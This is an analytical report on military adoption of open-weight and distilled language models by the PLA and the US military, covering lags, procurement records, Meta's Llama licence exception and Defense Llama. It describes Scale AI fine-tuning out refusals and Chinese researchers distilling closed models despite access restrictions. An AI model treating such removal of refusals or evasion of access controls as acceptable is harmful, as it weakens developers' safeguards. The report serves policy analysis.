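| Work | Institutions | Base model and release | Publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Academy of Military Science and two universities | Llama 13B, February 2023 | June 2024 | 16 months |
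| Simulated troops | NORINCO | Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | August 2024 | 13 months |
| Radar jamming | AVIC | Llama 2, July 2023 | October 2024 | 15 months |

Three papers are a small sample, but the lags are similar, and all are longer than a year. Academic writing and review can take many months, so the lags probably reflect the pace of Chinese journals and conferences as much as how quickly the engineers started work.

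Another paper, from June 2024, proposed using Llama in policing to summarise incident reports, classify events and help officers decide which calls to answer first. Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying such methods. This is a state use, but it has little to do with how quickly militaries gain access.

According to Cheung, Chinese researchers also complained that Llama's training data were too general for military work and contained too little Chinese. They soon had alternatives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at an institute of the missile manufacturer CASIC, fine-tuned a model from the Chinese GLM family to extract names, relationships and events from public reports (*Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*, 2024). Their paper appeared in December 2024, six months after ChatBIT's, and covered much the same kind of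 intelligence work. By then, withholding Llama would have done little to hinder such teams.

Recorded Future, an American security company, judged in its June 2025 report *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and the Chinese arms industry had very likely adapted models from Meta, OpenAI and the international research project BigScience, as well as from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The report also describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state defence institute proposed training a military model on intercepted signals, satellite imagery and reports from human agents, as well as public information. A patent application is even weaker evidence of use than a paper, since applicants can seek protection for something they have not built.

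### Training on the answers of closed models

OpenAI is on that list even though it did not publish the weights of its leading models. Researchers can distill a closed model because distillation requires only the model's answers. In a simple case of this, LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung, at Jamestown, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked these and found about two dozen more cases with military links. The full story, which MyJoyOnline carried, gives two examples that name a closed American model.

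The first example comes from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive military software but could not trust outside models with classified material. In a 2025 paper, they described having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, presumably none of it secret, and then training a Chinese model on the summaries so that model could do the job entirely inside military networks. In the second example, researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship.

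The other military examples in the Reuters story are weaker evidence of distillation from American models. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could help with navigation and targeting even after the drone lost contact with its operator. A team at the Academy of Military Science did the same with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not name an American model in either case, and engineers routinely use distillation to shrink their own models. The 80 documents show that Chinese military researchers use distillation widely, but not that every case involved copying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

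Cheung argues that the researchers want the models' reasoning steps, which are more valuable than the answers and expensive for the original developer to produce. He has read far more of the papers than Reuters described, so he may be right. But the two named cases don't show this, because they involved GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, cheap models used for simple work in bulk. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation in 2024, and neither was built to produce long chains of reasoning.

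The review still weakens the view that a developer can keep capability from a foreign military by keeping its weights private. American export controls restrict the chips needed to train a frontier model, but as TechRadar points out, they can't restrict the text the model produces. Developers' own barriers don't always work either. Anthropic says it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations, yet the North University researchers obtained Claude's output. In February 2026, according to Fox News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its geographic restrictions by sending requests through third parties. DeepSeek is a civilian company, and Chinese developers dispute such claims. Moonshot, for example, denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation.

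Keeping a model's weights private still considerably limits what others can copy. Distilling a closed model transfers only the skills that appear in the collected answers and usually produces a model weaker than the original, whereas downloading an open model provides all its abilities at once. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities and does not bring independence from frontier AI.

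Distillation also needs a model to train. Unit 96941 used a Chinese one, and a better base model would have learned more from the same summaries. Open weights provide general ability, and training on closed models' answers adds particular skills. Without strong published open models, distillation would be a much less useful shortcut for an army that lacks a capable model of its own.

Distillation also requires access to a model's answers. Military researchers can collect them from a publicly sold model, directly or through an intermediary, but would find this much harder with a restricted model like Mythos Preview. So for the most dangerous skills, restricting who can query a model probably gives more protection than keeping its weights private while selling public access.

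## DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military purchasing records

Purchasing records show what an army is doing sooner than research papers do. The ChatBIT paper, for example, came out more than a year after Meta released Llama. The PLA posts many of its tenders on a public procurement website, and a unit that wants a particular AI model can name it in the request. Researchers and reporters have searched these records for language models since early 2025. They have found DeepSeek named most often, with Alibaba's Qwen some way behind.

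### Five notices cited in Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China made the most recent search of PLA purchasing records for their joint report, quoted earlier on GLM-5.3. They announced the report on 20 November 2026 in the press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Most of it concerns American companies that build Chinese models into their products. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes five of the purchasing notices.

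| Date | Models named | What the military asked for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with both |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax | Comments on a plan to write software and build AI agents with these models, on an internal network without internet access |
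| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | A local model to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range on which the model would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

Some of the notices are closer to a purchase than others. A request for comments normally comes before a tender, so the buyer was probably still deciding on its requirements in May. In January the military was looking for hardware. The medical notice describes paperwork that any large hospital has.

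The July cyber range is the most worrying item, though its purpose is unclear. The military could use a model that breaks into computers there to simulate attacks for trainee defenders, or to rehearse real operations. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

The PLA had asked for much the same thing before. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has read thousands of the PLA's AI-related purchasing documents. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, quotes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province. The unit wanted a cyber range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models", and its list of capabilities included the same two phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The public record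 doesn't show whether the two units copied a supplier's standard description, in which case the idea had spread, or the first purchase came to nothing and the military was still looking for the product sixteen months later.

None of the five notices can be used to calculate an uptake lag, because IANS names the model families but not their versions. "GLM" in October 2024 could mean a model from the month before or from the previous year. Leaving the version unspecified may help the buyer, however. A unit with servers and software for the whole Qwen family can replace one version with the next by copying a file, so the uptake lag could be much shorter for later models than for the first.

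The October 2024 notice also shows that the PLA was interested in open Chinese models before DeepSeek became famous. In the same month, a research academy belonging to Norinco filed the patent application, described in the previous section, for a military intelligence model. Recorded Future's full account dates the filing to October, but its summary gives December. According to Recorded Future, the academy planned to start from ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. China's patent office granted the patent in May 2025.

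### Weeks after R1

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 on 26 December 2024 and of R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Several Chinese military bodies and suppliers then left dated records relating to the models, so R1 is the best public test of the claim that militaries adopt open models within weeks.

Recorded Future found the earliest DeepSeek reference in the purchasing records of the PLA and the arms industry in February 2025. That is 12 to 39 days after R1's release, or 37 to 64 days after V3's if the buyer meant the older model. By late May the company had counted more than 150 references, most of them from March onwards. Several of these refer to the same documents, so there were fewer than 150 documents.

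The earliest dated report of use is from March 2025, when the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command announced that it had authorised the "embedded deployment" of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. Daily Excelsior's *China's PLA deploys AI tool 'DeepSeek' in military hospitals, non-combat functions* reported this on 23 March, so the announcement came between 40 and 62 days after R1's release. The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* adds that the hospital kept its data on local servers, and that the People's Armed Police and the bodies that organise wartime mobilisation were also using DeepSeek. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists personnel management among the uses. All three accounts relay the same *South China Morning Post* story.

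DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by distillation, training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from the full 671-billion-parameter model. A PLA hospital therefore seems to have installed a model derived from an American one that was itself only about three months old. The hospital acted within weeks, but it did not get the best open capability of the time, because the distilled model was weaker than the full R1.

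Arms companies and suppliers adopted DeepSeek's models at a similar speed. TRS, a Chinese data company, announced on 11 March 2025 that it had added R1 to its own model and used the result for a program that simulates wars and international crises. The director of the science and technology committee at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites a Chinese news report of 2 May for his remark.

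| Event | Date | Time since R1 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DeepSeek reference in purchasing records | February 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks | Notice |
| Norinco's P60 vehicle | February 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks | Company demonstration |
| TRS's simulation model | 11 March 2025 | 7 weeks | Supplier's announcement |
| Central Theatre Command hospital | March 2025 | 6 to 9 weeks | Hospital's own announcement |
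| Cyber range in Anhui | March 2025 | 6 to 10 weeks | Notice |
| Shenyang aircraft designers | By 2 May 2025 | Under 15 weeks | Engineer's statement |

These lags are far shorter than ChatBIT's 16 months, partly because the records are of a different type. A purchasing officer can write a tender in days, and a hospital can announce a decision the day it makes it.

Open weights alone do not explain the rush. Zhipu and Alibaba had published capable models well before R1, yet Recorded Future found significantly more references to DeepSeek than to either company's models. DeepSeek's own earlier releases attracted little visible military interest, although TRS had adopted one as early as April 2024. The change in early 2025 was R1's quality and fame. DeepSeek's founder met President Xi Jinping that February, and civilian hospitals were installing the model around the same time. A military officer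 who asked for DeepSeek that spring was following a national trend and took little career risk.

Ordinary Chinese procurement is also quicker than American procurement, at least at the start. Recorded Future describes a November 2024 tender for a generative AI system that would scan online data for early signs of infectious disease. The buyer, probably a PLA body, published the bidding results in December. If a month between tender and results is typical, downloading a free model saves the PLA less purchasing time than it would save the Pentagon. The record does not show when the system arrived or how well it worked.

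### From request to use

The PLA's requests became more ambitious during 2025. McFaul and Bresnick found that one unit wanted a DeepSeek system in August for translating, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. R1 and V3 handle only text, so other software would have to analyse the images and flight paths, and DeepSeek might do little more than let staff ask questions in plain Chinese. Other buyers sought a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and a model for "psychological attack" and propaganda. In May a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to run a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

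Purchasing requests show what officers want, but they are poorly suited to revealing the first signs of operational deployment. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, use thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. CSET recommends continued monitoring of public sources, partly to catch early signs of deployment.

Contract awards are better evidence, because a buyer has agreed to pay. According to the Jamestown Foundation, private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek, ahead of the state-owned arms groups. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that is cleared for classified work and uses mainly Huawei chips. It has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, which suggests that some of the demand led to installed machines. But those contracts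 are for AI hardware, which can run many things besides DeepSeek.

TRS makes the most direct claim to have supplied the Chinese military. Its 2024 annual report lists the PLA's National Defense University, the National University of Defense Technology and "multiple defense departments" among the customers for a model that analyses public information, which TRS built on an earlier DeepSeek release. Recorded Future concludes from this that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work. It also warns that Chinese suppliers have reason to exaggerate what their products do, and it did not check their technical claims.

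The demonstrations attracted the most press attention and are the hardest to interpret. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records, opens with Norinco's P60, a vehicle unveiled in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support work on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, and Communist Party officials promoted it as a showcase for DeepSeek. Norinco could hardly have designed the vehicle in the few weeks between R1's release and the unveiling. It more likely added DeepSeek to an existing design, perhaps to interpret spoken or written orders, while older software did the driving.

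Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Planners working for 48 hours would have about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to judge terrain, forces and timing. The human figure must therefore refer to a much simpler task, such as filling in a table.

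According to Reuters, Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 for using DeepSeek to help a drone swarm decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft and other drones. The robot dogs in the same Reuters report have no known link to open-weight models. The PLA issued a tender for them in November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, seeking machines that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not determine whether the robots were delivered.

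The different searches also produced different totals. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen DeepSeek tenders and one for Qwen, and it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had found. Recorded Future does not share its source documents. Even the highest count would be a tiny share of what the PLA buys. Qwen appears in three of the committees' five notices, which may mean it has become more common in PLA purchasing since 2025, but the committees could have chosen the notices to illustrate a range.

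Some Chinese military researchers doubt that the models are ready. Those quoted by the Jamestown Foundation complain of unstable response times, tests on small samples, and tactical suggestions that assign targets too aggressively. Others fear that open software lets an enemy study and manipulate the system. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy reportedly called R1 too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. They may have meant one of the small distilled versions.

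Public reports describe day-to-day use only in hospitals and design offices. The committees' report came 21 months after the first DeepSeek notice, and no public source documents a combat unit that relies on the model. The PLA would not publicize such a unit, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists. It also prevents outsiders from calculating the fielding lag.

### Could the PLA have had the models anyway?

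DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese companies, and Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring civilian technology companies into the defence sector. McFaul and Bresnick point out that the PLA already asks for commercial products by name, including DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It could buy a language model in the same way, and a developer can install a closed model on a customer's isolated network. The PLA could therefore obtain Chinese AI models even if they were not publicly released.

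The committees' account of Zhipu suggests that a more direct route may already be in use. IANS reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. In American intelligence writing, that phrase usually means a judgement is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough to be more certain. The evidence may be in the report's classified annex.

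The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. A cyber unit might visit an AI company to buy a product, recruit staff or ask about security flaws in the company's systems. The month of the visit is suggestive, because Zhipu was withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 in the second half of August. If the visitors obtained early access, the bureau would have had a strong exploit-building model before the public could download it, and would have gained little from the later release. No public evidence connects the visit with the model, and the committees have an interest in the more alarming interpretation because they want tighter limits on Chinese AI.

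For the rest of the PLA, the public release of model weights probably matters more. A cyber bureau with headquarters-level contacts can send people to a developer's office, but a provincial hospital or a laboratory trying to buy sixteen chips has much less influence, and a small company like DeepSeek could not serve hundreds of such customers individually. Once the weights are public, any local contractor can install and adapt the model. The purchasing records fit this explanation, because the contract winners that the Jamestown Foundation describes are integrators, which build systems around other companies' models.

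Open release also gives the buyer a choice of supplier. The May 2026 request names models from four rival developers, and the medical notice accepts either of two models. A military that ran only one company's closed model would depend on that company for prices, repairs and new versions. With several downloadable model families, it can change its model or its contractor without changing the other. It can also fine-tune any of the models in-house on secret documents.

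The last advantage of downloading a model is that it creates no formal tie to the developer. Airbnb, the American rental company, told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, and that it has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA unit can also use a model without payment or an agreement. The developer can then deny any dealings with the military, perhaps truthfully, and foreign governments have no contract to cite when they consider sanctions. This makes some American accusations hard to assess. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The notices show that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but they are equally consistent with DeepSeek having done nothing more than publish its weights.

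The companies have said almost nothing. DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions in 2025 about military uses of AI. Alibaba "declined to comment" on military use of Qwen, according to the version of the story on DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, but did not respond to the request according to another version. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed a separate American complaint that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models. Neither the Chinese government nor Zhipu appears to have responded publicly to the committees' findings on the purchasing notices or the August visit.

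## Meta's 2024 decision to allow American defence use of Llama

PLA units could download DeepSeek's models without needing permission, but in early 2024 Meta's licence barred American contractors from using Llama for defence work. On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta made an exception for the US government and its contractors.

### The ban and the exception

Anyone who uses Llama accepts Meta's acceptable use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* contain the same military clause, which bars activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The listed examples include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", materials subject to ITAR (the American arms export rules), and weapon development.

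The clause could cover anything connected with armed forces, or only military work that might hurt someone. The narrow reading would already allow an air force mechanic to summarise a maintenance manual with Llama. Meta seems to have read the clause broadly, because the uses it announced with the exception included work on maintenance documents.

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, wrote that Llama was now available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their private partners. He named 14 companies:

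- the defence and intelligence contractors Anduril, Booz Allen, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI
- the consultancies Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte
- the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake

He did not name any military service or intelligence agency as a user. The only federal agency he named was the State Department, for work on problems such as access to safe water. He also did not say which countries Meta meant by "closest allies". In a report carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, a Meta spokesperson named them as Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which with the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Meta later added more allies.

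Most of the uses Clegg described were office work. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data, and Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds. Scale AI, whose project came closest to combat, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses.

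Clegg argued that "widespread adoption of American open source AI models serves both economic and security interests". He expected one open standard for AI to emerge, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part, and he wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. But Linux and Android spread mainly through civilian use, so even if he was right, it is not obvious why the Pentagon had to use Llama. Meta also had a political motive, since a model that American forces rely on is harder to restrict. According to the Deccan Herald report, its executives feared harsh regulation of open models, and the ChatBIT story had made them more worried.

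The exception was probably not a reaction to ChatBIT, though. Meyer doubted that anyone could assemble so many partners in a couple of days, and Scale's disclosures about its own work support him.

### Lockheed Martin's tool and Defense Llama

Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on the same day that it had added Llama to LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own computers. It said more than 40,000 of its American employees were already using "the capability". That figure may count users of the tool rather than of Llama, since the tool could have run on other models before. Lockheed didn't say which version of Llama it had used, so the uptake lag could be from under four months, for Llama 3.1, to almost 16 months, for Llama 2. The users worked for an arms manufacturer, and nothing in the announcement indicates that soldiers had the tool.

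Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for the military and available only to government users through Donovan, Scale's software platform. Scale trained it on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policies. The company claimed that the model could help planners work out how an adversary might attack an American base and how to counter the attack.

Scale also wanted to stop the model from refusing military questions. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop (*Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, 2024) that general models had refused questions about war planning even from approved officials on classified networks. He said an officer who is told during an exercise to seek a diplomatic solution "will get very upset". Scale's engineers fine-tuned the model on examples of suitable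 answers. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide further training, to make it write in the style of an American intelligence report.

Tadross showed the reporter two questions that another commercial model refused and Defense Llama answered. One was which munition to use against a hardened building near a civilian facility, and the other was what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The demonstration showed that Scale had reduced refusals, but it did not test whether the answers were right.

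Weapons experts found serious mistakes in the answer that Scale used to advertise the model. The Intercept (2024) showed them an image from Scale's website in which a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with little collateral damage. The model suggests three, weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, said that the United States has no 500-pound penetrating bomb, and that advice is worthless without more information about the building. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be most dangerous for a non-specialist, who would be less likely to question the wrong details. Scale replied that the image was not meant to represent the real product's answers, and added the caption "for demo purposes only".

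The best evidence of use is Tadross's statement on launch day that "some users from combatant commands and other military groups" already had the model on certain networks. (Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber.) He would not name the units or the networks. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept that no American targeting cell was using such a model to choose weapons. Scale did not say whether any customer did. Tadross's account is enough to show that military staff tried the model, but not that they used it routinely.

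Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, so the uptake lag for Defense Llama was at most 200 days. The true lag is shorter, because people were using the model before it was announced. DefenseScoop reported that Scale had spent the past year on the project, which is longer than Llama 3 had existed, so Scale presumably began with the training data or an older model and switched when Llama 3 came out.

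Scale also had a head start on security approval. It said in 2023 that it had put the first language model on a classified network, for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Adding another model to an approved platform should be easier than getting a new system approved. On the day Scale launched Defense Llama, OpenAI announced a limited deal to supply ChatGPT to the Pentagon for unclassified work only. Open weights may have helped Scale reach classified networks first.

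### What the ban had prevented

PLA-linked researchers ignored Meta's old ban on military use, as ChatBIT and the Llama papers from AVIC and NORINCO show. The common claim that the ban held back American contractors needs qualifying.

The ban did not stop the contractor Scale for long. Scale had Defense Llama running before Meta announced the exception, and it described the model as a collaboration with Meta, which was also a Scale investor. Scale therefore evidently got Meta's agreement privately, which companies without such connections had less chance of doing. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies and their partners can now request permission for a banned use by email, and Meta decides case by case.

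The US Army also fine-tuned a Llama model while the ban applied. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe three generations of TRACLM, a model that an Army research centre fine-tuned on more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents. They chose RedPajama as the first base model, partly because its standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict what the model is used for. For the second they used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took eight hours to train. The centre's Monterey branch had posted versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the name TRAC Monterey, by 22 December 2023, five months after Meta released Llama 2.

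The researchers seem to have been careful about how they used Llama. The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v2-7b-instruct* lists Meta's licence, calls the project academic research and puts direct use in military tasks out of scope. But the card also warns of "extreme hallucination", which would be reason enough not to use the model for real work. The team switched to a Mistral model for the third generation, but Ruiz and Sell don't mention the licence as a reason.

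| System | Base model and release | Evidence | Uptake lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, second generation | Llama 2, July 2023 | Army research model posted by December 2023 | At most 5 months |
| Defense Llama | Llama 3, April 2024 | Users at combatant commands by November 2024 | At most 6.5 months |
| LMText Navigator | Llama, version not disclosed | Lockheed staff using the tool by November 2024 | Unknown |

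These lags are well below the 13 to 16 months for the Chinese papers on Llama, but journal delays again make the comparison unfair.

The ban probably did little to reduce the Army's capability. Ruiz and Sell tested several models on 577 questions, mostly from officers' courses. The third version of TRACLM, which was not built on Llama, answered 69.9% correctly, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with no Army training, answered 72.9% correctly. With so few questions, the three-point gap could be due to chance. Armies that respected Meta's ban had other free models of about the same quality.

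### Can a use ban work on open weights?

The case against use bans is that they bind only people already inclined to obey. For a PLA institute considering breaking a licence, the chance of discovery, the chance of a lawsuit and the size of the penalty are all close to zero. Meta states in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model. The ChatBIT researchers published their work under their own names and suffered no known penalty, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American company's terms against the army. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, has assets in the United States and lawyers who check licence terms. On this argument, Meta's ban kept Llama from American forces while leaving it available to their rivals.

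Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, go further and question whether courts would enforce such terms even against Americans. They found that no developer had sought damages or an injunction. Developers had only suspended some accounts, which does not stop someone who runs a model on their own computers.

If the legal threat is so weak, American companies must have other reasons to comply. One is reputation. The cloud companies on Clegg's list also sell Llama to ordinary customers, and Scale depended on Meta's money and cooperation, so a breach could have hurt them much more than a lawsuit. Another is liability. A contractor usually has to assure the government that it has the right to use the software it supplies, and a licence term untested in court is enough to worry a cautious lawyer.

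There is less evidence of actual restraint than these reasons would suggest. The Army's model card is one ambiguous example. Another is that Lockheed and Scale publicised their work only when Meta allowed it, though they may have been following a joint publicity plan. Nobody seems to have documented a contractor that rejected Llama because of the ban.

Refusals trained into a model are a better obstacle than a licence, because they also affect people who ignore the licence. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models not to produce what their policies forbid. Refusals are still a weak obstacle, since Scale reduced them with ordinary fine-tuning and the ChatBIT team was fine-tuning its model anyway.

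The ban failed to keep Llama from a hostile army. It was more useful for limiting what Meta's business partners did, and people who object to American military use of AI could reasonably value it for that.

Meta kept the ban on military use for everyone else. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, has the same military clause and adds a rule against removing safety measures. Read literally, the new rule means a company would also need Meta's permission to copy Scale's work on refusals. A military outside the exception that downloads the model therefore still needs Meta's consent to use it, unless it is willing to break the licence.

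### After Llama

By 2025 Llama was part of several American defence products. Meta (2025) listed SOFChat, a chat platform for Special Operations Command, and a model from the start-up EdgeRunner AI that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. Meta claimed that SOFChat helped staff produce intelligence reports 18 times faster, but did not explain how this was measured.

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, a closed model that Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break with the Llama family. Meta cited safety concerns for not publishing the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. For the first time, defence users could not download Meta's newest flagship model.

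Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Apache 2.0 does not ban military use, so a PLA laboratory may use Glimmer on the same terms as the US Army. Meta's earlier policy was to ban all military use of its open models, which it later relaxed for the US and allied countries.

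On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of its larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta's flagship is closed again, however, as the company intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Alexandr Wang, the Meta executive who explained this by citing security and performance, was Scale's chief executive when it launched Defense Llama.

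Muse Spark Open has its own licence, whose reported conditions are commercial. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to others as an online service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Lockheed might avoid this by using the model only in-house. Scale supplies models to the government through Donovan, so it would probably need an agreement. Any contractor would also have to check whether the military clause from the Llama licences still applies.

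Defence users who built on Llama can keep running it, since Meta cannot withdraw the weights. According to Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, the company was still offering defence models based on Llama 3 in February 2026, when the base model was 22 months old. If Scale switched to a Muse model, it could reuse its collection of doctrine and sample answers but would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, and perhaps the security review.

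## Open models in the Pentagon's own AI programmes

Scale's Defense Llama gave American planners an open-weight model in 2024, but the US military can also buy closed models that were more capable than Llama. An open model saves it time only if downloading the model makes some step faster than buying from a vendor would. The Pentagon's largest AI programme runs entirely on closed models, and its history shows which steps are slow.

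### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a portal where troops, civilian staff and contractors can use generative AI for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government went live on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. Claude never became available there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

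OpenAI had reached its agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, so signing a contract did not cause the delay. Work on the military version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff would be entering sensitive information, so engineers had to build it separately from the commercial version. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A former defence official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". Both new products had to reach Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for cloud systems that hold unclassified data. The work on ChatGPT Mil took about seven months, far longer than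 the Pentagon's 30-day goal for new models.

Staff began using GenAI.mil quickly once it was available. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that over 1.7 million people had used the portal by the end of August, out of more than 3 million staff. Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) had given nearly the same figure two months earlier, so most of the people inclined to try the portal had apparently done so by July. The total includes anyone who logged in once, so it doesn't show how many staff rely on the portal.

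Officials disagree about how useful the portal is. One told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The second official blamed the lack of API access and the inability to build agents or connect the portal to an inbox. Access may vary, since Pentagon trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The second official's complaints are about how the Pentagon connects the models to its systems, so replacing Gemini with a downloaded model would not by itself resolve them.

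### gpt-oss, Nemotron and Reflection

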